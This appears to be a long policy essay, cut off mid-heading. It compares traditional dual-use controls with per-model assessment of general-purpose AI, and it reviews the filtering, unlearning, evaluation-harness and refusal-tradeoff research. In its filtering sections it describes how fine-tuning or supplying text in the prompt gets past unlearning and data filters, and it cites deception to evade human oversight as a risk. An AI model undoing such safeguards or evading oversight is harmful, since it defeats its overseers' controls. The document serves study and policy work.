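# Dual-use assessment of general-purpose AI: the limits of judging each model, and the alternatives

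## How dual-use assessment works and how it came to be applied to AI models

A thing is dual use when it can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. Export-control officials use the term more narrowly, for civilian technology that also has military uses, and biologists use it for techniques that can yield either a vaccine or a weapon. Dual-use assessment means judging what harm such a thing could do, and in whose hands, then attaching a control to it, such as a licence, a condition on funding or a ban. Governments have long assessed machine tools, chemicals and electronics this way. They later began assessing experiments on dangerous pathogens and, from about 2023, AI models.

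Per-model assessment applies this method to AI. An assessor judges one named model, and the verdict and any resulting controls apply to that model. The models assessed are mostly general-purpose, meaning they can do many different tasks and companies build them into many different products. The method was developed for things like machine tools and microbes and may or may not suit these models, but its earlier use shows what it needs in order to work.

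### An export licence, step by step

In the United States, most exports of dual-use goods, software and technology are governed by the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. According to BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR*, five facts about a transaction determine what an exporter must do: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do.

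Suppose a firm wants to sell a high-precision milling machine to a manufacturer abroad. It first checks whether the regulations cover the machine. Some goods fall under another agency, and software or technology that is already public is mostly exempt, with exceptions such as certain encryption software. Neither exclusion applies to the milling machine, so the firm finds the entry on the Commerce Control List whose technical description the machine meets, and notes that entry's Export Control Classification Number. The firm may classify the machine itself, but it still needs any required licence if it makes a mistake. It may also ask BIS for a classification, which BIS must provide. Items that are covered by the regulations but fit no entry are classed as EAR99, and are largely low-technology consumer goods.

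The firm next considers the destination. Every entry lists one or more reasons for control; entry 6A007, in the category for sensors and lasers, lists national security, missile technology and anti-terrorism. The firm looks up those reasons on the Country Chart, a grid of destinations against reasons. An X in the relevant cell means the firm needs a licence unless a standing exception applies. Many cells are empty, and most US commercial exports need no licence, according to BIS's *Commerce Control List Classification*.

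An exporter may need a licence even if the cell is empty. Only three of the regulations' ten general prohibitions depend on the list and the chart. The other seven concern conduct and, unless otherwise specified, apply to everything the regulations cover, including EAR99 goods. They forbid the firm to ship to a prohibited end user or for a prohibited end use, to deal with an embargoed country without authorisation, or to go ahead knowing that a violation is about to occur. BIS describes some of these provisions as "catch-all" sections. An exporter must apply for a licence even for an otherwise licence-free item if it knows the item is meant for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or for the missiles that would deliver them, in certain named destinations. The exceptions available for listed items generally do not apply here. A firm that needs a licence and has no exception applies to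 BIS, which grants or refuses the licence.

The item's place on the list is therefore only the start of the assessment. An exporter may be able to ship a milling machine to one buyer with no paperwork but be barred from shipping the same machine to another. BIS first issued these steps in 1996, and controls on end users and end uses have long accompanied the lists. Export control has never relied on the item alone, so it is not open to the objection, sometimes made by critics of per-model assessment, that it ignores the user. That objection may or may not apply to a particular AI policy.

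### Research on pathogens

A committee of the US scientific academies wrote in the National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004) that it was futile to imagine that governments could physically restrict access to dangerous pathogens and techniques as they restrict access to fissile material. The committee also wrote that the distinction between permitted and forbidden research "cannot be made a priori, stated in categorical terms, nor confirmed by remote observation."

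The National Academies committee therefore proposed a trigger for review instead of a ban. It named seven classes of "experiments of concern": those that would show how to defeat a vaccine, make a microbe resistant to useful drugs, increase its virulence, make it spread more easily, change the range of hosts it infects, help it escape detection, or make an agent or toxin usable as a weapon. A proposal in any class would go first to an Institutional Biosafety Committee, a local panel that would weigh risks against benefits case by case. Some 400 institutions had already registered such panels with the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The National Academies committee preferred this self-governance to regulation because the judgments were qualitative and needed scientific expertise. It expected the list of classes to grow.

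U.S. policy is now considerably stricter. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July, replaced the 2024 policy and the oversight established in 2012, 2014 and 2017. It bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which it defines by two conditions. The work must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of at least one of seven outcomes, such as greater transmissibility or resistance to treatment, and it must be capable of significant negative consequences for society. If a project only might reach such an outcome, an independent panel reviews it, and an agency may fund it if the panel finds that the work falls outside the definition. The lead scientist attests in writing to his or her own assessment before applying, and the institution certifies the application. A false attestation can lead to a loss of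 federal life-science funding for up to five years. Much of the system is not yet in place. Funding agencies have until mid-November 2026 to issue guidance, and NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps research that NIH has flagged on hold until NIH's own requirements are ready.

The new policy is only partly the shift from a list-based approach to a risk-based one that the government describes. It still relies on a list, now of seven research outcomes, most of which restate the classes of 2004. But its definition of a biological agent covers almost any microorganism that can cause harm, so a researcher cannot clear a project by checking a name against a register. Screening of mail-order DNA is due to change in the same direction on 13 October 2026. According to *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026), suppliers will have to catch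 sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, whereas the older test was whether a sequence resembled something on a government list. As of 2 October, the government had not issued the guidance it had promised to make the standard workable.

The 2026 U.S. policy still allows purely computational research, including building models and designing novel agents on a computer, unless it involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concern. The restrictions begin when a proposal includes plans to create or modify the agent in a laboratory. Meanwhile, a group of agencies monitors how AI affects the field.

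### Four assumptions, and a tool that fits them

Both regimes work to the extent that four conditions hold. The item must be stable, because a classification is useful only if the item delivered is the same as the one classified. Its functions must be bounded, so that a technical description, such as a machine's number of axes and its tolerance, predicts what it can do. Somebody must be able to list its dangerous uses in advance, because a use that nobody thought of won't be listed or trigger a review. Finally, the item must have an identifiable holder, a person or firm whom the authorities can refuse, inspect or punish.

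None of the four holds perfectly even in the fields where the method began. Research projects change direction, so the 2026 policy requires scientists to stop and report when a change raises the risk. Export lists miss some items, and the catch-all provisions cover part of what they miss. In biology, assessment moved from named agents to outcomes because a list of names will always be incomplete. But the four still mostly hold in these fields, where a milling machine, for example, doesn't gain unrelated capabilities after it leaves the factory.

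Some AI tools fit the assumptions nearly as well. In 2022 Urbina and colleagues reported using a model that normally designed drugs to design toxic molecules instead. The review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* recounts that the model produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical-warfare agents and new structures that the software predicted to be even more toxic. Nobody synthesised or tested any of them, so the toxicity of the new ones is only a prediction. The researchers withheld operational detail and published the result as a warning. According to the review, they demonstrated how easily someone could redirect such a tool and how much it would then produce.

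Although the finding was alarming, the tool is easy to assess. It only proposes molecules with chosen properties, and its worst output can be described in a sentence. A known group held it and could decide who else would get it. An official could write a control-list entry for such software and predict fairly well what it would cover. Stability is the weak point, because the tool was easy to redirect and software is easy to copy, but an assessor who knows that the tool can run in either direction can allow for this.

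A single general-purpose model, by contrast, may draft contracts, debug a payroll program, tutor a chemistry student and search source code for security holes. Its developer will not have foreseen every use its customers find.

### Carrying the method over to models

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, applied the term "dual-use" to AI models by defining a "dual-use foundation model". The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) reproduces the definition in full. Such a model is trained on broad data, generally uses self-supervision (learning from the data itself rather than from labels people have added), has at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and is applicable across a wide range of contexts. It also shows high performance, or could easily be modified to show it, at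 tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The order gave three examples of such tasks: substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyber operations through automated discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities; and evading human control or oversight by deception.

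This definition derives from the control-list entry, but a list entry works because the item's functions are bounded, and here a lack of bounds is one of the conditions for coverage. The list of dangerous uses is also open-ended, because its three examples follow the words "such as". The clause about easy modification covers what someone could turn the model into as well as the model as it stands, so the definition loses some of the stability that a list entry assumes. Only the parameter count resembles the technical measurements on an export list, and it is a poor guide to capability. The U.S. AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, warns that size, training data and computing power have limited precision as indicators of capability, which is why the use of training compute as a legal trigger remains contested. President Trump rescinded the order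 in January 2025.

BIS extended export control proper to AI models that same month, in an interim rule of 15 January 2025 widely known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule added a control on the weights of certain advanced "closed-weight" models. Weights are the trained parameters that in effect make up the model, and a closed-weight model is one whose developer has not published them. These would have been the first US export controls on model weights, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. The weights received their own entry, numbered 4E091, on the same control list as machine tools and lasers.

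Unlike a lathe, a model covered by the new entry can reach a foreign company without being shipped, because the company can train it on computers rented from an American cloud provider. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* explains that the rule therefore presumed that providing certain cloud services to certain customers would lead to an unauthorised export of a 4E091 model. To control the models, BIS had to regulate a service that could be used to create them.

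On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule (BIS, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reported that BIS officials had been told not to enforce it in the meantime. The department said the requirements would have stifled American innovation. The episode gives no evidence about whether a list entry for model weights can work, because nobody ever applied for a licence under it in the ordinary way. Export controls were again applied to individual models in June 2026, through an order against two named models.

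### Model, system and deployment

Much of the later argument depends on distinguishing three terms that people often use interchangeably. The *model* is the set of trained weights. A *system* is the model together with its software, safeguards, computing budget, and tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter. A *deployment* is a system as offered to particular users on particular terms. The same model might power a shop's help desk, where it can do little except answer questions about parcels, and an agent that writes and runs code for hours on a customer's servers. These are two systems and two deployments with quite different potential for harm, but they would receive a single verdict under per-model assessment.

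Weights do nothing on their own, so every test of a "model" is in practice a test of a system, even if that system is only the weights, a text prompt and the program that runs them. The institute's draft guidance, the official American version of the method, accounts for this by recommending evaluation during training, after training and again once somebody has built the model into a product. When testers attack the safeguards, the institute suggests that they consider trying the model without safeguards, with them, and inside a downstream system. It also states that misuse risk depends on attackers' motives and resources and on society's defences, as well as on the model.

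### The testing chain

Developers usually go from a concern about a model to a judgment about it through a series of linked steps. The institute's draft, which is voluntary, describes these steps in some detail.

It starts with a threat scenario, which the institute calls a threat profile. Before training begins, the developer writes down who might misuse the model, what sequence of tasks would lead to harm, which of those tasks the model could help with, and what the harm would be. One capability may need several profiles, because a criminal gang and a hostile state, for example, would both want software that finds vulnerabilities automatically but would use it differently. Since the model does not exist yet, the developer estimates its abilities from those of similar models already in use.

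Testers cannot run the scenario itself, because making a weapon or attacking a real hospital would be dangerous, unethical or both. They instead choose proxy tasks that require the same skills. For the gang, this might mean breaking into practice networks built for the purpose. For its safeguard tests, the institute adds that a proxy should be at least as easy as the real harm, because failure at an easier task suggests failure at the harder one, while success does not settle whether the harder one is possible. Testers can run cheap automated tests first and keep the expensive, realistic ones for cases where the cheap ones give worrying or inconclusive results.

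A model's first attempt at a task seldom shows its best performance. Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out that performance by rewriting prompts, training the model further, or building a scaffold, which is software that supplies tools, memory and a way to work in steps. A reassuring result means little if the testers made only a half-hearted effort. The institute therefore tells evaluators to allow for any gap between their own effort and what an attacker could manage. Companies do not always do so. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's promise to run in-depth tests, with prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tool use, whenever preliminary tests cannot rule out a hazardous capability. The reviewers gave that developer half marks for its justification of these methods because it had named reasonable techniques without connecting them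 to the effort a real attacker would make.

Assessors then need to compare the result with a baseline. A model that explains only what any library book explains adds little danger, even on a sinister subject. The relevant measure is marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people could already do with other tools. The institute asks developers to consider existing models, other software and the barriers that remain, such as the difficulty of obtaining materials. The verdict depends a good deal on the baseline, because comparing the same test score with last year's best model and with a search engine can give opposite answers.

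For each threat profile, the assessor then estimates how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. Many company frameworks express the result as whether the model has reached a capability threshold. The release decision comes afterwards and is a separate judgment, because it also depends on what safeguards are available and how well they work. The institute wants evidence of how well safeguards work before a developer relies on them. A developer may release the model, restrict it, add protections or wait. Where safety depends on keeping the weights secret, the institute advises going ahead with development only once the risk of theft is low enough.

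Each step in inferring real-world risk from test results is imperfect. The institute concedes that performance on one task may be a poor guide to performance on another that looks closely related, that testers may lack an attacker's time and expertise, and that controls on physical materials may affect the real risk more than the model's capabilities do.

### What the procedure does well

Still, the chain has merits that any alternative would have to match. The most obvious is that it allows a decision before any harm occurs. Courts and police mostly act after the damage is done, whereas a developer who finds in testing that a model can carry out a serious cyberattack can still decide not to release it. The 2026 life-science policy puts the scientist's attestation before the grant application for the same reason.

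Dual-use assessment also produces concrete claims. Another laboratory can check a claim that a particular model, with stated tools and effort, completed a given share of certain tasks, whereas an argument about whether AI is dangerous can go on indefinitely. The institute asks developers to describe their evaluations in enough detail for others to reproduce them. If a verdict is wrong, others can use the record of the evaluation to find the error.

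The main advantage of assessing the model is that its developer can be held accountable. The initial developer knows the most about how the model was made and controls its initial release, and a precaution taken early can reduce risk in every product that firms later build on the model. A regulator who wants an explanation can question one company, whereas a scheme that began with the uses might have to start with thousands of customers. However, the institute acknowledges that in many cases the developer shares responsibility with the cloud providers, hosting platforms and application builders between the model and its users.

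## Whether a model's harmful uses can be separated from its harmless ones

Critics of per-model assessment argue that a general-purpose model leaves the assessor with no good verdict to give. Their argument has three premises:

1. The same capability serves harmful and harmless uses. A model that can write a persuasive email can write a fraudulent one.
2. What makes a use harmful often lies in facts the model does not have, such as who is asking, who owns the computer under test, or what the user will do with the answer.
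3. A verdict on the model applies to the capability, whoever uses it and for whatever purpose.

The verdict must therefore either allow both the harm and the benefit or forbid both. The argument applies to a regulator's decision about a model and to a rule the developer trains into it, because in each case somebody decides in advance, without knowing the facts of the particular case.

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, make this case with the example of a phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening a malicious link or attachment. Such an email might tell the recipient to open a document because a project deadline is close. Many honest emails do the same. The malicious part is the web page or attachment, which the attacker has no reason to show the model. To be sure that a model never wrote a phishing email, a developer would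 have to stop it from writing emails at all.

Narayanan and Kapoor find the same pattern in biology. Somebody trying to make a biological weapon has to obtain materials, culture cells without killing them or becoming infected, and then spread the agent. Most of their questions would be about synthetic biology in general, so ruling out any help would require a model to refuse all bioengineering questions. A propagandist could use even a perfectly truthful model for disinformation, by asking it for accurate summaries of news stories and adding misleading context afterwards. They cite research in which true but misleading posts contributed 50 times as much to vaccine hesitancy as false ones.

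None of these people needs a jailbreak, a trick that gets the model to break its rules. Developers may eventually fix jailbreaks, but a model that resisted them would still write the email. Narayanan and Kapoor compare trying to make a model nobody can misuse to building "a computer that can't be used for bad things". They want most defences placed outside the model, for example in the scanners that check incoming mail.

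A year earlier, Anderljung and Hazell described the same difficulty in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023) but drew a less sweeping conclusion. Nearly every attempt to stop bad uses of AI also hinders good ones, which they call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. For example, a question about the best ways to hack a certain network could come from a criminal or from the network's own security staff. They generally prefer to act later, by limiting the damage or punishing the culprit, because more facts are available by then. But they support restricting a capability when later measures are too weak, the potential harm is high, and a restriction can be designed to mostly spare legitimate users.

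To judge whether a restriction is worth its cost, they multiply two ratios:

- Value ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)
- Targetedness ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of legitimate uses caught) × (average effect on a caught misuse ÷ average effect on a caught use)

The product is the harm prevented divided by the value lost, so a result above 1 favours the restriction. The formula restates the critics' dilemma in terms of quantities, which vary enormously in practice.

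### A filter on single requests

Suppose a model receives 10 million requests a month to find flaws in code, and 1 in 10,000 is malicious. The provider runs a filter that correctly classifies 99% of malicious requests and 99% of legitimate ones. The filter stops 990 of the 1,000 malicious requests, but it also stops 99,990 of the 9,999,000 legitimate ones, so under 1% of the requests it stops are malicious.

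The filter is quite accurate, but legitimate requests are so numerous that a small error rate among them swamps the real catches. The result therefore depends heavily on the base rate, meaning the share of all requests that are malicious:

| Malicious share of requests | Malicious requests stopped | Legitimate requests stopped | Malicious share of those stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99,000 | 99,000 | 50% |
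| 1 in 1,000 | 9,900 | 99,900 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 990 | 99,990 | 0.98% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99 | 99,999 | 0.1% |

At the original base rate, half of the stopped requests would be malicious only if the provider cut the error rate on legitimate requests from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000 while still catching 99% of the malicious ones. The critics' second premise makes this unlikely, because a filter that has only the text of a request must treat an attacker and a system's owner alike when they send the same words. The assumed 99% catch rate is already generous for such requests.

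Whether the filter is worth having also depends on the harm per case. If each wrongly refused request wastes $5 of a programmer's time, the filter costs legitimate users about $500,000 a month. It breaks even if the malicious requests it stops would have caused an average of about $505 of damage each. If the average is only $50, the filter prevents less than $50,000 of harm and the provider should drop it. But if 1 malicious request in 1,000 would have led to an attack costing $100 million, the average harm is $100,000 and the filter prevents about $99 million. It is then clearly worth the cost, even though more than 99% of the requests it stops are innocent. If only 1 request in 100,000 is malicious, the break-even point rises tenfold to about $5,050, which is still far below $100,000.

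A very severe harm can justify a restriction even if almost everyone it affects is a legitimate user. Anderljung and Hazell apply this reasoning to the drug-design software that researchers repurposed to design toxins. They suggest offering such tools only through an online interface, which could withhold compounds above a set level of toxicity. They propose an approval process for scientists who need those results to develop countermeasures. The severity of the harm also justifies spending more to make the filter precise.

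The calculation assumes that an attacker gives up after a refusal, but he might reword the request or get the same help from another tool. It also covers only one request at a time, while a provider that examines everything an account has done has much more evidence. And $5 may badly understate the loss to legitimate users, since many people who look for flaws in code are trying to fix them. If a refusal leaves a hospital's software unrepaired, the result may be a successful attack. In cybersecurity, the value of a use and the harm of a misuse often come from the same flaw, so a more capable model tends to increase both.

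### Exceptions, and O'Keefe's reply

Narayanan and Kapoor say that, "with a few exceptions", AI safety is not a property of models, and they give two exceptions within misuse. One is AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used, so a model needs no further context to refuse. The other is the reproduction of memorised copyrighted text. The second premise fails in both cases because the output alone is enough to identify the problem.

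Narayanan and Kapoor first listed intimate images made without a person's consent as an exception, then withdrew the example after a reader objected. A model cannot determine whether the person depicted has agreed, so it can prevent non-consensual images only by refusing all intimate images. Narayanan and Kapoor still consider that blanket refusal worthwhile, whereas refusing to write any email would be hard to justify. They thereby concede that a rule at the level of the model can be the better choice even when harmful and harmless requests are as hard to tell apart as they are with phishing. It is the better choice here because the benefit lost is small compared with the harm. The three premises can therefore all be true without settling which of the two bad verdicts is less bad.

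Cullen O'Keefe replied to the essay in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024). He agreed with several of its points but argued that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model, and at other times on the system or the deployment. He thought that finding the best place takes skill and careful thought, and that blanket statements ruling out either option do not help.

O'Keefe's point is about where to act, while Narayanan and Kapoor mostly ask whether anyone can call a model safe without knowing how people will use it. Both can be right, since a model's lack of virology knowledge does not make it safe in every setting but does lower one risk in all of them. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that they do not regard testing models or training them to refuse as useless. The remaining dispute is about how often changing a model prevents enough harm to outweigh the lost benefits, and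 there is some experimental evidence on that.

### Removing a body of knowledge

A developer can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, rather than rely on the model to tell good requests from bad. Early attempts used unlearning, which adjusts a trained model so that it performs badly on a chosen subject but tends to hide the knowledge without removing it. Anyone who has the weights can restore the knowledge by fine-tuning, or training the model a little further on chosen text. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Ignorance* that several hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer consistently undid existing unlearning techniques.

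O'Brien and colleagues removed the material before training began. Their harmless stand-in for knowledge of biological weapons was a public set of multiple-choice questions on topics such as virology and the genetic engineering of viruses. They had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on those topics. Their stronger filter dropped every training document that contained at least two of the terms, about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. A weaker version passed flagged documents from the last stage of training to a second program, which restored those it classified as harmless. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without the filters, each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The two-step filtering used less than 1% as much computation as the training.

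The filtered models scored at about chance when they had to rate each possible answer without seeing the alternatives, and they showed no measurable loss on unrelated subjects. The researchers then attacked them by fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. The models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps, over ten times as many as the best post-training methods had withstood. One of those methods, circuit breaking, disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking but did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

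This is good evidence that developers can keep a narrow body of knowledge out of a small model, but weaker evidence about real attackers. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very much. Each attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and someone able to run it could run a longer one. They expect suitable text to be scarcer, since the harmless stand-in set alone reportedly cost its makers more than $200,000. The models also performed well below other open models of their size, and multiple-choice questions measure factual knowledge, which is only part of what a weapon-maker needs.

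The filter failed when the researchers put the abstract of the relevant scientific paper into the prompt: the filtered models answered questions about it well. Adding circuit breaking made models worse at using such material, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with a supplied text. A model can therefore use a fact it never learned if someone supplies it, although O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find the text may not need the model much.

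Two later experiments tried to separate harmful knowledge from harmless knowledge more precisely. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases from the training data, rather than whole documents as O'Brien and colleagues had, because harmless documents often contain a few sentences of unwanted material. They could not train models large enough to have dangerous abilities, so they treated medicine as the knowledge to remove and biology as the neighbouring field to keep. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation, compared with about one-thirtieth when they removed whole documents. It scored close to chance on two sets of medical examination questions. It became slightly worse at biology but no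 worse at other subjects.

The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging, though the largest model was still tiny by commercial standards. Restoring the medical knowledge took 13 times as much fine-tuning text as reversing RMU did, a leading unlearning method that pushes a model's internal representation of a subject towards random noise.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) added active suppression to filtering. They also used medicine as the stand-in, and removed the fifth of the training text that was most medical. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting a sample of the removed documents. At about 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to bring the model level with an unfiltered one, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. The side effects fell mostly on biology, the nearest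 field. On their measure for examination questions, where higher is worse, scores rose by 4.09 for medicine, 0.59 for biology and 0.16 for general subjects. Filtering alone had already raised the biology score by 0.44, so suppression added fairly little to that damage.

In absolute terms, 2.09 million tokens is not much text. Glarou and Jaggi trained on roughly 20 tokens per parameter, so the attack needed about one ten-thousandth as much text as the original training. Filtering alone failed after 100,000 tokens in their experiment but withstood 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*. The two experiments differed in size and subject, and also in how they measured failure. Glarou and Jaggi considered a defence defeated once the model predicted the wording of medical articles as well as an unfiltered model did, while O'Brien and colleagues tested factual knowledge with questions. A model may well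 learn the style of medical papers long before it learns their content.

Developers of specialised biological models already filter their training data. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the makers of Evo 2, a genome model, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes plants and animals. The makers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins. Both did so before anyone had tested how well this safeguard resists tampering in such models.

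Filtering separates one subject from another, not harmful uses from harmless ones. The choice of medicine as a stand-in shows this, because a model without medical knowledge is as useless to a nurse as it is to a poisoner. The critics' first premise therefore still holds, since whatever the filter removes had both kinds of use. But much less benefit is lost if the developer can limit the filtering to a subject that few people need. For a handful of dangerous topics in virology, the added safety may easily justify the loss. The case for filtering is weaker if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the hard part of making a weapon is general laboratory work, because a model with those topics removed could still help with all of that work.

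### Specialist biology and software flaws

Filtering training data to separate harmful uses from harmless ones looks harder when the skill is finding flaws in software. O'Brien and colleagues offer part of the reason. Earlier researchers had found that filtering out toxic text sometimes made their models easier to provoke into bad behaviour. To reconcile that with their own success, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works on precise knowledge, which a model can learn only from a small subset of documents. It works poorly on general tendencies that need no such knowledge, such as rudeness or a willingness to comply with harmful requests.

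Finding a software flaw fits neither description well. It involves reading the code, working out what the program will do with input its author did not expect, and trying that input. Programmers do much the same when they debug. A developer could filter lists of known flaws and tutorials on exploiting them out of the training data, but most of the skill comes from code and discussion of code, and a model trained without those could not program. The person hunting for the flaw also normally supplies the code in the prompt. This resembles the one test that the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* failed outright, in which they were given the necessary information.

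This reasoning is plausible, but the three filtering experiments do not test it, because all of them removed biology or medicine. Studies of how benchmark scores rise together might seem to support it indirectly, because if coding skill were inseparable from a model's general ability, nobody could reduce that skill without making the whole model worse.

Models' scores on different tests strongly tend to rise together. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyzes 156 models on ten benchmarks and reports that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation in scores. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) puts the figure at 79.4% for a recent group of frontier models. Earlier studies reviewed in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) found average correlations of 0.56 and 0.73 between tests, where 1 would mean that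 scores rose together perfectly.

Coding ability is sometimes partly independent of a model's general ability. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), scores on a coding test and a test of difficult general knowledge have a correlation of only 0.04, although some of the paper's correlations rest on as few as five models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) shows that one number per model predicts most scores well, but it also cites an analysis that found a second component, which distinguishes models that are strong at coding and weak at vision and mathematics. Developers can evidently make a model better at coding than its general level would suggest. But these benchmarks do not separate programming from finding flaws in code, so they do not show whether developers can make a model that is good at the first and bad at the second.

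Correlations across models are poor evidence about what a developer can remove from one of them. Scores rise together partly because a company that spends more on computation and data improves almost everything at once. Rathi and Radford's models scored close to chance in medicine but kept their general science, so a developer can deliberately separate subjects that normally improve together. The general factor covers tests of knowledge as well as coding. If it made flaw-finding inseparable from other abilities, it should make specialist biology inseparable too, but the filtering experiments suggest that it does not.

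The case for treating software differently therefore rests on how the task works, and the benchmark evidence adds little. To test it directly, researchers could apply the *Deep Ignorance* design to code. They would train matched models with and without text about security, give both unfamiliar programs, and compare how well they find flaws and how well they do ordinary programming. If removing the security text made a model much worse at finding flaws but not at ordinary programming, developers could offer the same trade-off in cybersecurity that they can now begin to offer in virology.

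## What besides the model decides what it can do

The filtering experiments compared models under identical test conditions, so the researchers could attribute a difference in scores to the training data. An assessor of a commercial model needs a verdict that holds under other conditions too, because customers will run the model with software, tools and budgets the assessor never tried.

Measured performance depends on at least seven things:

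Score = f(W, P, S, T, C, G, E)

Here W stands for the weights from the main training run, P for any later training, S for the scaffold, T for the tools, C for inference compute (the computation a model uses while working on a task), G for the safeguards and E for the testers' skill at elicitation. The score also depends on which tasks the testers choose and how they mark them.

Each test covers one combination of these factors. If an assessor keeps the weights and the testing team the same, and each of the other five factors has only three settings, there are 3⁵ = 243 combinations. Measurements from 2026 mostly suggest that the 242 untested combinations would not all give much the same score as the tested one. If they did, a verdict on the model would be reliable.

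### Scaffold, computing budget and tools

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. Players explore each game, work out the goal and plan their moves, and the score reflects how few moves they need compared with human players. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. Both were published on the same day in September 2026.

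The main difference was the scaffold, which ARC Prize calls a harness. Its Standard harness treats every company's models alike, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which summarises a conversation once it grows long. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort:

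| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort made a large difference in the Standard harness but hardly any with the Provider Adapter, so the Standard results alone would mislead an assessor about how much it matters. With the Provider Adapter, Astra with no reasoning effort beat its own best Standard score by 34 points. Scores near 100% have little room to rise, which explains part of the difference. Even so, an assessor could not have found the combined effect of the two factors by measuring each separately and adding the results. More effort also did not always help, since Astra did worse in the Standard harness on low effort than on none.

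OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) uses the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to explain how a harness can lower a model's score. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra also support this conclusion. ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, already used both settings, so the official test had understated what those products could do.

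ARC Prize uses a plain harness because it wants to compare companies' models on equal terms and believes that a truly general AI should solve the games without special help. This suits a fair comparison between models, which needs identical conditions, but an estimate of how dangerous one model could be needs the best conditions anyone can arrange. People easily confuse the two. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a widely repeated comparison, which TNW had itself published, set Astra's 99.9% with the Provider Adapter against Sol's 7.8% with the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness.

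The computing budget has a similar effect in tests that are closer to misuse. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models on a set of cybersecurity tasks and stops each attempt after 2.5 million tokens. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, this cap keeps results comparable over time but understates what current models can do. Under the cap, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six tasks that AISI expects to take an expert more than eight hours, and without it the model always solved the sixth too. In larger exercises AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and still expects a bigger budget to improve results. This dependence on the budget at test time is a problem for any law that uses training compute as its trigger.

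It is hard for an assessor to hold a model's tools fixed, because a capable model can write its own. When ARC Prize gave Astra a sandbox, a closed-off space for running code, Astra built planners, search programs and sometimes small software libraries for individual games. ARC Prize treats the results from that set-up as the combined performance of the model and its tools. An assessor who lists only the tools supplied at the start may miss important ones that the model builds later.

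Even a simple search tool could change the verdict on a model. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could use a scientific abstract supplied in the prompt, so a verdict based on their scores without that help might not hold for a product that can search for the abstract.

### Training after the main run

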